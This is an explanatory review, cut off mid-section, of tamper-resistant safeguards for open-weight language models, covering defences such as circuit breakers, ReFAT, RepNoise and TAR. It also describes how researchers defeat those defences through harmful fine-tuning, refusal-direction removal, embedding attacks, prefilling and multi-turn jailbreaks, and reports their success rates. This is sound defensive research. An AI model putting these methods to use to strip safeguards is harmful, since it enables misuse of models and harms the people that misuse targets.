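# Tamper-resistant safeguards in language model weights and the attacks on them

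## What a tamper-resistant safeguard is

A tamper-resistant safeguard is a change to a language model that stops it from giving harmful help, even after someone with full access to the model has tried to undo the change. These safeguards matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Several research groups proposed them in 2024, and other groups have since tested how much tampering they survive.

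A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a current model, that determine how it predicts what comes next in a text. Developers set them in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents and acquires most of its knowledge, including some chemistry, biology and computer security that the developer might prefer it not to share. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a much smaller set of examples to shape how it behaves. In refusal training, which is one kind of fine-tuning, the developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for refusing, until it declines such requests by default.

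Much of what protects a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, is outside the weights. The developer can filter requests and answers, watch accounts for misuse, and withdraw a model that turns out badly. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast that case with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI can't recall those copies or monitor what people ask them. A filter that comes with an open-weight model is a separate program, so the user can choose not to run it. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, review the available kinds of safeguard and find two left for open-weight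 models: limiting what the model is able to do, and training it to behave. Both are in the weights, which the attacker has.

### How little it takes to undo refusal training

The best-known demonstration is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models, each on ten harmful requests with compliant answers. GPT-4 then graded the models' replies to 330 other harmful instructions. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of replies with the worst grade rose from 1.8% to 88.8%, at a cost of less than $0.20. For Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, it rose from 0.3% to 50%, and to 80% with fifty examples. The ten-example attack on the Llama model took five weight updates.

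Users can also weaken a model's refusals unintentionally, by training it on harmless data. After one pass through Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's figure rose from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten some of their safety training, or that training for helpfulness conflicts with it.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine tampering attacks, which change a model's weights or internal activations, on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, tuning each attack for each model. They scored the replies with StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how compliant, specific and convincing a harmful answer is. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge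 and reasoning. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best on it, and the models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without an added defence reached 0.86 to 0.90. Larger models were no more resistant in a smaller trial, where Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93. OpenAI reported a similar result for its own gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), where a short round of further training brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to 0% while maintaining benchmark performance.

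The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many users have neither the skill nor the wish to do any of this. They may not need the skill if they can download a model that someone else has already modified. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) counted more than 6,500 models on that platform in July 2026 that were tagged as having had their safeguards removed.

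### The definition, and the numbers that go into it

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) treats the problem as a game with two moves. The defender releases a model with weights $\theta_G$ that carry a safeguard $G$. The attacker then has unrestricted access to those weights but limited computing power, enough for about 500 steps of fine-tuning. The power is limited because an attacker with enough computing power for a large fraction of pretraining could train a model with no safeguard in the first place.

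The test of a safeguard uses a safety metric, which the attacker tries to lower, and a capability metric, which measures whether the model is still useful. The safeguard is tamper-resistant if $\text{capability}(\theta_G)$ is high before any attack and $\text{safety}(\text{attack}(\theta_G))$ stays high across a broad range of strong attacks. The definition doesn't specify thresholds for "high" or "broad", so tamper resistance comes in degrees and is always relative to the effort an attack requires. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that a defence can at most make this laborious. A claim of tamper resistance is therefore not very informative unless it specifies the attacker's resources.

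Tamirisa and colleagues measure safety and capability in two ways, using benchmarks that recur in later tests. For dangerous knowledge, the safety metric is the error rate on WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge of the field surrounding a weapon rather than how to make one, on the assumption that a model without that knowledge would lack the hazardous part too. Guessing gives 25% accuracy, so a defence can only remove accuracy above that level. Llama-3-8B-Instruct with no extra defence scores 70.5% on the biosecurity questions but only 47.8% on the chemical ones and 46.4% on the cyber ones, which leaves little more than 20 points to remove in those two fields. Capability in this setting is accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, excluding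 the subjects closest to the dangerous one.

Researchers usually measure refusal by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under a given attack. HarmBench supplies a standard set of such requests and a judge model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) give that judge each request with its reply, and it outputs yes or no to whether the exchange is harmful. HarmBench covers only attacks by prompt, so researchers who study tampering change the weights before running it. The corresponding capability metric is MT-Bench, in which another language model grades multi-turn conversations from 1 to 10. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 8.1.

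The definition needs both metrics because a useless model can do well on the safety metric. Suppose the defender overwrites all the weights with random noise. The model now scores 25% on WMDP, and 500 steps of fine-tuning will not teach it biology, so it is close to perfect by the safety metric. Only the capability metric rules it out, because it also scores 25% on MMLU and cannot write a sentence. Actual defences fall somewhere between this model and an unprotected one, and a safety result alone does not show where.

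The noise model also shows a fault in some measures of harm. As a control, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (*Representation Noising*, 2024) fine-tuned a model with random weights on 10,000 harmful questions and answers. An automatic classifier rated its output between 0.82 and 0.86 for harmfulness, higher than the 0.72 to 0.74 that Llama-2-7b-Chat reached after the same attacks. The random model had no knowledge to give away, but it had learned to imitate the style of its training examples, and the classifier did not distinguish imitation from help. This is a good reason to measure capability after the attack as well as before it, as Hossain and colleagues do. When they pushed Qwen3-8B to be as harmful as possible without regard to capability, its MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model may be of little use to a criminal, even though it complies readily.

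### Four conditions for a successful defence

Rosati and colleagues judge a defence by four conditions, which members of the group had set out a few months earlier in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024). These conditions overlap with the definition above but require more in places.

Resistance is the number of training steps an attacker needs to push the model past a harmfulness limit chosen by the defender. Tamirisa and colleagues instead fix the attacker's budget and measure the resulting harm. The earlier paper distinguishes a strong form of resistance, in which no amount of fine-tuning gets past the limit, from a weak form, in which getting past it takes more training than the attacker's budget allows. It suggests that the strong form might come from cryptography, with weights that nobody can modify without authorization. Defenders usually aim for the weak form.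 *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) still uses this framework, assuming an attacker with a set training budget and free choice of training settings, and tries to make harmful fine-tuning slow.

Stability requires the defended model to perform about as well on harmless tasks as the original did. This is what the capability metric measures, and it is the condition the noise model fails. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* adds that the defence should not make the model less safe in other ways, such as by making it easier to trick with a prompt.

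A defence must generalize because the defender never sees the attacker's data. One that holds only against the examples used to build it is useless in practice. The easier test attacks with held-out questions from the same field the defender trained on. The harder test uses a different kind of harmful data. For example, the defender might train against toxic text and then face an attack that uses harmful questions and answers. The authors leave open how much generalization of this harder kind anyone can realistically expect.

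Trainability requires that people can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes, at roughly the normal speed. The definition by Tamirisa and colleagues does not include this condition, so a model could pass their test and be impossible to adapt, although adapting a model is one of the main reasons to want its weights. The condition is optional, since a model that nobody can retrain is still protected. But the authors expect that without it, ordinary users would be under pressure to remove the defence just to get their work done. Trainability is also hard to combine with resistance, because harmful and harmless fine-tuning are the same procedure applied to different data, and the defence has to block only the harmful kind.

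### What a safeguard resists, and what it changes

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer what its developer trained it to refuse. It doesn't change the weights, and it also works on closed models. A tampering attack needs access to the weights or the activations. Resistance to jailbreaks is poor evidence of resistance to tampering. Tamirisa and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with its ordinary refusal training, resisted HarmBench's jailbreaks but had an average attack success rate of 72.5% after five fine-tuning attacks. Researchers have mostly worked on the two problems separately. Circuit breakers and refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) began as defences against jailbreaks, while RepNoise and TAR began as defences against fine-tuning. But someone who has the weights can use whichever kind of attack is easier, or both at once.

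Refusing to answer is also different from lacking the knowledge to answer. Dombrowski and colleagues measured the two separately in Meta's Llama-3 family, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They measured refusal by counting how many openly dangerous requests about biological weapons each model answered. They measured knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, whose questions are innocuous enough that models rarely decline them. Before tampering, most of the models answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests. With safeguards removed, they answered up to 95%. Tampering hardly changed accuracy on WMDP, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest. Refusal training had therefore changed which requests these models answered without removing their knowledge, and the larger models had more knowledge to reveal once they stopped refusing.

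Fine-tuning on harmful examples might teach a model new things, which would make that conclusion less certain, but an attack that involves no training avoids this problem. Refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's activations, the refusal direction, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Kuo and colleagues edited this direction out of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and its attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 7% to 97%. (They counted a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the edit worked, so a single attempt would succeed less often.) The edit added no information to the model, so the model already had the knowledge it used in its answers.

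A safeguard can make a model fail WMDP either by removing knowledge from the weights or by suppressing its expression, and the two can look identical until someone attacks the model. Failing WMDP therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is safer than one that merely refuses. In tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, RMU, a method for making a model "unlearn" a subject, cut the biosecurity score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 70.5% to 31.2%, not far above guessing. After fine-tuning attacks, mostly of about 500 steps, the score was back at 64.9% on average. The model may have learned some of this afresh from the attacker's data, and the score alone doesn't show how much. But such a quick recovery is hard to explain unless most of the knowledge was still in the weights after RMU.

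Rosati and colleagues think this is the general pattern. They read earlier studies as showing that safety training suppresses or routes around a model's harmful representations (the internal activation vectors that encode harmful text) without erasing them, which would explain why a little fine-tuning brings the behaviour back. Removal is the more ambitious goal. A developer can attempt it on a finished model, or can try to make it unnecessary through pretraining data filtering, which leaves dangerous material out of the text the model first learns from. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), counts filtering among the most promising approaches so far.

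## Circuit breakers and refusal feature training, two defences against jailbreaks

Circuit breakers and refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) both change a model's internal representations and are designed to withstand jailbreaks and attacks on the model's activations. The papers that introduced them don't report what happens when an attacker fine-tunes the defended model. Tamirisa and colleagues later fine-tuned a model with circuit breakers and found that it then complied with most harmful requests (see the next section). Jailbreaks and activation attacks still matter for open-weight models because an attacker can use them without training the model.

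### How circuit breakers work

A model with ordinary refusal training tends to refuse in the first words of its reply. An attacker who gets the model past that point can often obtain the whole harmful answer, because the internal representations that produce such answers are still intact. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, use training to disrupt those representations directly. They reason that many different prompts can lead to the same harmful answer, but the model's representations while writing it don't depend on the prompt, so a defender who disrupts them doesn't have to foresee the prompts.

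Their main technique, representation rerouting, uses two sets of examples. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers, which the researchers had an uncensored model write. They left out any that closely resembled HarmBench's requests, to keep the later test fair. The retain set contains text that the model should go on handling as before: ordinary conversations, harmless questions that sound dangerous and, for Llama-3, some examples of correct refusals. Llama-3 already refused most harmful requests, so it rarely entered the states that the researchers wanted to disrupt. They therefore removed the request from some examples and gave the model only the harmful answer.

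During training, the researchers keep a frozen copy of the original model and run each example through both versions. For text from the circuit breaker set, they compare the original representation $r_{\text{orig}}$ with the new one, $r_{\text{new}}$, using the rerouting loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{r_{\text{orig}} \cdot r_{\text{new}}}{\|r_{\text{orig}}\|\,\|r_{\text{new}}\|}\right)$$

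The fraction is the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Real representations have thousands of dimensions (4,096 in Llama-3-8B), but two are enough to show the idea. For example, the original representation of some harmful text might be $(3, 4)$, a vector of length 5. If the new model represents the text in the same way, the loss is $(9 + 16)/(5 \times 5) = 1$, the highest possible value. If the new representation is $(4, -3)$, the loss is $(12 - 12)/25 = 0$, because the two vectors are at right angles. Stretching the original vector to $(6, 8)$ would leave the loss at 1. Reversing it to $(-3, -4)$ would give a cosine of $-1$, which the formula replaces with zero, so moving past a right angle doesn't lower the loss any further.

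For text from the retain set, the loss is the ordinary distance between the two representations, $\|r_{\text{orig}} - r_{\text{new}}\|$. It is zero if nothing has changed, and about 7.1 if $(3, 4)$ has become $(4, -3)$. The total loss is a weighted sum of the rerouting loss and the retain loss. The rerouting loss has all the weight at the start, and the retain loss gradually gains weight until the two are equal at the end. Training takes 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one GPU. The rerouting loss doesn't specify what the model should write instead of the harmful answer, so a model with circuit breakers sometimes refuses in normal sentences and sometimes breaks down into gibberish.

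Zou and colleagues tested the defended models on HarmBench with direct requests and nine kinds of attack. The average attack success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B-Instruct. Prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, succeeded 84.9% of the time on the original Llama model and 3.3% of the time on the defended one. The success rate of an attack that steers the model's activations away from refusal fell from 91.2% to 8.7%. For comparison, the researchers tested a Mistral model that another group had trained on jailbreaks from GCG, an automated search for strings of characters that make a model comply. That model resisted GCG slightly better than the one with circuit breakers (7.8% against 11.2%), but its average attack success rate over all the tests was 31.7%.

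The defence seemed to do little harm to normal use. MT-Bench scores fell from 8.05 to 8.00 on Llama-3 and from 7.60 to 7.53 on Mistral. On 500 harmless requests from real conversations, Llama-3's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. But testers reported problems after spending longer with the model. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) surveyed professionals who had tried to break it. One reported that a question as innocent as what doctors do could end in gibberish once the answer mentioned disease, and others found that they had to restart the conversation after one such breakdown. MT-Bench has few questions near dangerous subjects, so it would largely miss this problem.

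### Stronger attacks on circuit breakers

The first serious challenge came within weeks and concerned attacks on input embeddings. A model converts each piece of a prompt into a vector, called its embedding. An embedding attack adjusts these vectors directly, so it can use inputs that nobody could type. Zou and colleagues had reported that it succeeded 9.6% of the time on Llama-3 and 15.7% on Mistral, both with circuit breakers. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found these figures suspiciously low, since attacks that can change the input without limit normally succeed every time in other fields. They improved the attack's search method and starting point, which raised the success rates to 51.7% and 57.2%. They then generated 20 replies for each request during the attack, instead of one, and reached 100% on both models.

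Part of that last increase comes from counting more attempts, although a real attacker could also try as often as they liked. The result removes the evidence that circuit breakers give any lasting protection against this attack. It doesn't show that they are weaker than other safeguards, because the same attack succeeded 100% of the time on three models without circuit breakers, including Llama-2-7b-Chat. The attack needs access to the weights, so it matters little to a company that keeps its model private. Schwinn and Geisler consider it mainly a threat to open-weight models.

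Later work also weakened the case that circuit breakers protect against ordinary prompts. Automated jailbreak searches usually look for a prompt that makes the model likely to begin its reply with a particular agreeable phrase. This works poorly against circuit breakers, because the model can begin agreeably and then become incoherent. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, instead directed the search using a judge model's scores of how harmful the target's actual replies were. Against Llama-3 with circuit breakers, success rose from 2% to 23%. It reached 50% when they gave the search harmful answers that the original Llama-3 had already produced, though only on the requests for which they had such answers. Their attack succeeded 73% of the time on Llama-3 without circuit breakers, so at this level of effort the defence still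 stopped many attempts. Some of the successful replies also degenerated into stuttering towards the end.

Stronger attacks removed most of this advantage. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, adapting their methods to each one. Against circuit breakers, they used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write jailbreaks, rewarding it according to how the target responded, and reached a 100% attack success rate on HarmBench. They attribute these failures to training defences on a fixed set of attacks, though this describes circuit breakers only loosely, since they are trained on harmful text rather than jailbreaks. The result shows that circuit breakers do not stop a determined attacker with ample computing power. The study did not set out to measure how hard each defence was to break, so it leaves open how much harder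 circuit breakers make an attack, which is what matters for tamper resistance.

People can also get past circuit breakers by spreading a request over several messages. Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one prompt. Li and colleagues gave human testers up to 30 minutes per attempt in an ordinary chat window, with no access to the model's internals. The testers succeeded on 51.7% of 240 HarmBench requests, while six automated attacks combined succeeded on 8.3%. A successful attempt took 13.9 minutes on average. The comparison somewhat favours the human testers, because several people could try the same request and adapt to the model's replies, though real attackers can do this too.

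The testers did even better against Cygnet, a closed model from the company Gray Swan that combines circuit breakers with other safeguards. Almost every attack in the original paper had a 0% success rate against Cygnet, but the testers reached 70.4%. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which studies an attack that resubmits a request with random changes until one version works, reports 5% success on Cygnet with the standard attack and 67% with a system prompt designed for the purpose.

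*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, offers an explanation for the weakness in longer conversations. The researchers automated Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless questions and moves towards the harmful one by building on the model's own answers. It succeeded in 54.2% of trials on Llama-3 with circuit breakers and 64.2% without them. The researchers then trained a small classifier to tell from the defended model's representations whether a reply was harmful. It was 99.9% accurate on single-turn examples. They applied it to the harmful final replies of five Crescendo conversations. The more of the preceding conversation they gave the model, the fewer of the reply's words the classifier labelled harmful. When they replaced the conversation with a blunt request for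 the same thing, it labelled more of the words harmful again, although the reply was identical.

This is evidence against the premise of circuit breakers, that the representation of a harmful answer doesn't depend on how the attacker obtained it. Training had rerouted the representations for blunt requests, and Crescendo produced different ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier may have picked up some difference between the two kinds of text other than harmfulness. But an experiment in the original paper is also evidence against the premise. When Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers on one category of harm, such as cybercrime, how well they protected against another depended largely on how similar the two categories were.

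### The refusal direction

ReFAT builds on the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues identified in 2024. To find it, researchers run a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones through the model, and record the representation $h^{(l)}(x)$ of each request $x$ at layer $l$, usually at its last token (the last piece of text before the model replies). The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

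$$r^{(l)} = \underset{x \,\in\, \text{harmful}}{\text{mean}}\ h^{(l)}(x)\ -\ \underset{x \,\in\, \text{harmless}}{\text{mean}}\ h^{(l)}(x)$$

Suppose a model's activations have two dimensions and average $(5, 2)$ for harmful requests and $(1, 2)$ for harmless ones. The difference is $(4, 0)$, so the refusal direction is the horizontal axis. Removing it from a harmful request at $(6, 3)$ gives $(0, 3)$. The request keeps its vertical value, which could represent its topic, but loses the feature that marked it as harmful, so the model tends to answer it. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) uses an attack that instead sets the horizontal value to the harmless average, giving $(1, 3)$, because harmless requests in Llama-3 don't centre on zero and setting the value to zero made the model perform worse.

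Yu and colleagues argue that jailbreaks work in much the same way. They took successful prompts from four kinds of jailbreak and measured how each had shifted the model's representation of the original request. The shifts pointed away from the refusal direction far more than chance would explain. The researchers then reran the jailbreaks while holding the refusal feature at its value for the original requests, and the attacks mostly stopped working. This is stronger evidence, because it shows that the jailbreaks depended on the change and didn't just cause it. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found the same pattern with six jailbreaks, which weakened the refusal feature by up to 83%.

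### Training a model to refuse without it

If jailbreaks work by suppressing the refusal direction, a defender can imitate them by removing it during training. ReFAT fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and for about half of the training steps it removes the refusal direction from the model's representations of those requests. The model then has to recognize harm from whatever other information is left. With $R$ for the refusal directions at the layers concerned, $H(x)$ for the representations of request $x$, and $p$ for the probability of removal, the loss is:

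$$\mathcal{L} = -\,p\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log f(y_r \mid x_r,\, H(x_r) - R)\big] - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log f(y_r \mid x_r,\, H(x_r))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log f(y_u \mid x_u,\, H(x_u))\big]$$

Here $f$ is the probability that the model gives to the desired reply. The first term rewards refusing a harmful request $x_r$ with the direction removed, the second rewards refusing it with the direction in place, and the third rewards helpful answers $y_u$ to harmless requests $x_u$. Yu and colleagues found that $p = 0.5$ gave the best balance. Because training changes the model's representations, they recompute the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. They remove the direction only during training, so the finished model runs like any other.

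ReFAT takes little compute because it doesn't search for attacks. To find the refusal direction, it only has to average the model's activations on a few requests. In conventional adversarial training, the defender looks for a new attack at each step, which can mean running the model thousands of times. R2D2, the method behind the GCG-trained Mistral model above, needs 2,566 forward passes (runs of the model on an input) and 6 backward passes (calculations of how to adjust it) per training step. Two methods that search for harmful changes to embeddings or activations need 11 of each. ReFAT needs an average of 1.5 forward passes and 1 backward pass.

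The saving is worthwhile only if removing this direction is a good substitute for the attacks that a search would find. Yu and colleagues compared the refusal direction with 99 random ones and found that, when taken from the last few layers, it was nearly the most damaging of the 100. This is weak evidence, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is unlikely to have much to do with refusal. The results on actual jailbreaks are better evidence. The table gives attack success rates in percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over three judge models. The middle column is for a control model trained on the same data without removing the direction.

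| Attack | Original model | Same data, direction kept | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct requests) | 10.4 | 4.91 | 7.60 |
| GCG (automated search for a suffix) | 27.1 | 28.3 | 13.3 |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the prompt) | 29.9 | 29.1 | 11.5 |
| AutoDAN (a genetic algorithm varies the prompt) | 2.07 | 1.45 | 0.85 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 7.13 | 7.22 | 5.54 |
| Removal of the refusal direction | 53.3 | 50.8 | 10.4 |

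The control shows that the extra refusal data did almost nothing against GCG and PAIR, so the improvement there comes from removing the direction. The drop from 53.3% to 10.4% in the last row is the largest, but it is also the least surprising, since ReFAT trained the model on nearly the same attack. The attack was a mild one, too, since Kuo and colleagues got nearly every request past the similar Llama-3.1 model by trying many variants of the edit. The drop in PAIR from 29.9% to 11.5% says more about generalization, because no PAIR prompts appeared in training. The cost in usefulness was small: MT-Bench fell from 7.24 to 6.98 and MMLU from 65.9% to 65.2%. (Yu and colleagues used a different MT-Bench judge from Zou and colleagues, so the two papers' scores aren't comparable.)

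Several of the prompts that still got through had a GCG suffix that led the model to answer in Italian or heavy slang, and it then complied. Yu and colleagues computed the refusal direction from requests in standard English, and they suspect that the model learned to be cautious mainly in that setting. They suggest using more varied requests. Like circuit breakers, this defence was weakest against the attacks that least resembled its training data.

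### Attackers who look for another direction

ReFAT trains a model to keep refusing when one refusal direction is removed, but an attacker with the weights can study the defended model and look for others. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, point out that ReFAT leaves harmful and harmless requests as easy to tell apart in activation space as before. An attacker can therefore estimate a new refusal direction from different prompts, at a different layer or at a different point in the text. ReFAT does recompute the direction throughout training, but always by the same procedure and from the same pool of requests. Circuit breakers have a related weakness. Brugere and colleagues cite a model with circuit breakers that survived the removal of one refusal direction but was broken by an attack that removed several at once.

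Their study is also a rare independent test of both defences. They trained eight models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, using each of six published methods, including ReFAT and circuit breakers. They then attacked the resulting models with prefilling and four ways of editing refusal out of the weights. They scored the quality of the replies as well as their harmfulness, so that a model couldn't do well by producing nonsense. Their own method, INSEP, which trains a model to keep refusing while making harmful and harmless requests harder to separate, had the best average score across the eight models. Because they designed both INSEP and the benchmark, the ranking needs confirmation from other researchers.

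Coalson and Hong attribute the weakness to how models organize refusal. Several directions contribute to refusal, but removing one was enough to disable it in the four models they examined. They call such a safeguard "fail-open", meaning that when one part fails, the model complies. In their view, ReFAT strengthens the existing mechanism without adding a second one that could work alone. Their alternative applies the idea behind ReFAT in rounds. In each round, they find a refusal direction, remove it along with those found earlier, and train the model to refuse anyway. Against models trained this way, six kinds of jailbreak had an average success rate of 1.6%.

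Other successors use a single direction or change the refusals themselves. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) introduces DeepRefusal, which removes the refusal direction at random layers and token positions during training and also trains the model to recover after a harmful opening. In its tests on Llama-3, computing the direction once balanced safety and usefulness better than recomputing it during training, as ReFAT does. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that varying how refusals open can spread refusal over more directions, which makes removing one of them less effective. These methods address attackers who edit activations or weights along chosen directions. Fine-tuning doesn't require finding a direction, and Brugere and colleagues exclude it from their benchmark as a separate threat.

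## RepNoise and TAR, two defences against fine-tuning

RepNoise and TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) are training methods from 2024 meant to make a model hard to fine-tune for harmful use. RepNoise is designed to erase the internal representations that harmful fine-tuning builds on. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail. Both methods did well in the original papers' tests but failed when other researchers repeated those tests with small changes.

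### How RepNoise works

Rosati and colleagues train a finished chat model on harmful questions, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. The training minimizes a loss with three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The stability term is the model's ordinary prediction error on harmless text, and keeping it low preserves the model's skills. The ascent term is the same error on harmful answers, but it has a minus sign, so training makes the model worse at predicting them. The noise term measures how far the model's representations of harmful text are from random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the noise and ascent terms.

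Without the noise term, a model can become bad at predicting harmful text by changing mainly its last layers, while the earlier layers still encode that text as before, so an attacker has little to repair. If the representations are pure noise, they carry no information about the text for later layers to recover. For a single activation with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the distance from noise is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$. An activation that averages 3 on harmful text, with a variance of 1, gives a distance of 4.5, and training can reduce this to 0 only by moving the average to 0. In practice, RepNoise uses a related measure that is easier to estimate from a sample of texts, and applies it layer by layer.

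### What RepNoise withstood

The main test used Llama-2-7b-Chat and BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions and answers in 14 categories. The attacks used 1,000 or 10,000 examples at three learning rates (the size of each weight update). A classifier scored the model's answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1. The undefended model started at 0.05 and reached 0.47 to 0.74, depending on the attack. With RepNoise, the score after an attack was between 0.08 and 0.13. A version without the noise term reached 0.77 under the strongest attacks, so the other two terms were not enough on their own.

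The defence barely changed the model's performance on the benchmarks that Rosati and colleagues chose. MMLU accuracy fell from 46% to 45%, and the defended model learned five harmless tasks about as well as the original. It also resisted attacks that used categories of harm missing from its training, with scores of at most 0.14. Those categories came from the same dataset, though, so this was an easier test of generalization than a different dataset would have been.

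Rosati and colleagues attribute the result to "depth", meaning that RepNoise changes representations throughout the model and not only near the output. To test this, they repeated the defence training while freezing some layers, so that their weights couldn't change. Freezing the earliest layers (0 to 10) left no protection, and attacks brought the score to 0.72 or 0.73. When they froze the middle layers (10 to 20), the weakest attack reached only 0.13, but two stronger ones reached 0.55 and 0.56. Freezing layers 20 to 31 made almost no difference.

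The pattern supports their explanation, with one exception. Freezing only the last layer let the 10,000-example attack reach 0.67, while freezing layers 20 to 31, which include the last one, held it to 0.13. Depth doesn't explain this difference, which may reflect how much RepNoise's results vary between training runs. The defence survived three passes through the attacker's data with one random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), but with another it failed after one pass at a learning rate from the main test.

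The paper also reports successful attacks. Training on 10,000 examples at a higher learning rate brought the score to 0.74, as did training on just 100 examples from HEx-PHI, a different set of harmful questions. The same attack with 100 BeaverTails examples reached only 0.06. When the researchers extended the defence with other HEx-PHI examples, the score for the HEx-PHI attack fell to 0.01, so a defender who knows what data the attacker will use can fix this weakness. Training on toxic text was harder to defend against. A model defended with BeaverTails reached toxicity scores of 0.63 to 0.68, and under the weakest attack it was more toxic than the undefended model, which scored 0.40.

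### How TAR works

RepNoise changes the model's representations in the hope that fine-tuning will then fail. TAR includes the fine-tuning in the defence's own training. Tamirisa and colleagues first apply an ordinary safeguard. For dangerous knowledge, they use Random Mapping, which pushes the representations of hazardous text towards fixed random vectors. They then repeat a procedure with two loops, 750 times for the knowledge version:

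1. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the current model for 64 steps, usually on hazardous text.
2. At points along the way, the defender measures how well the safeguard has held, using hazardous text that the attacker didn't train on.
3. In the outer loop, the defender adjusts the weights from before the attack to improve that result, while also preserving the model's performance on harmless text.

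The whole procedure minimizes:

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights before the attack, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is the tamper-resistance loss measured after the attack, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is the loss on harmless text. The two $\lambda$ values set the balance between resistance and usefulness.

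TAR treats the attacker's changes to the weights as fixed. This is an approximation, used because calculating exactly how each original weight affects the model after 64 training steps would take too much computation. Suppose a weight starts at 2 and the attack moves it to 5, where the tamper-resistance loss has a slope of 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the defender subtracts 0.3 from the original 2, and the next simulated attack starts from 1.7.

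The choice of tamper-resistance loss mattered. The attacker minimizes cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the correct next token. The obvious defence, maximizing cross-entropy, can make training unstable because cross-entropy has no upper limit. The model also learned to make the attacker's loss very high for the first few steps, after which it quickly fell.

Maximizing entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all possible tokens, gave better results. Entropy does have a maximum, which for Llama-3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens is $\ln(128{,}256) \approx 11.76$, reached when every token is equally likely. With this loss, the simulated attacker eventually failed at every step of the inner loop. In one test attack of 1,000 steps, far longer than those in training, the attacker's loss never fell below 7. The same attack succeeded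 in under 20 steps on a model treated with LLMU, an older unlearning method.

### TAR's results and the problem with averages

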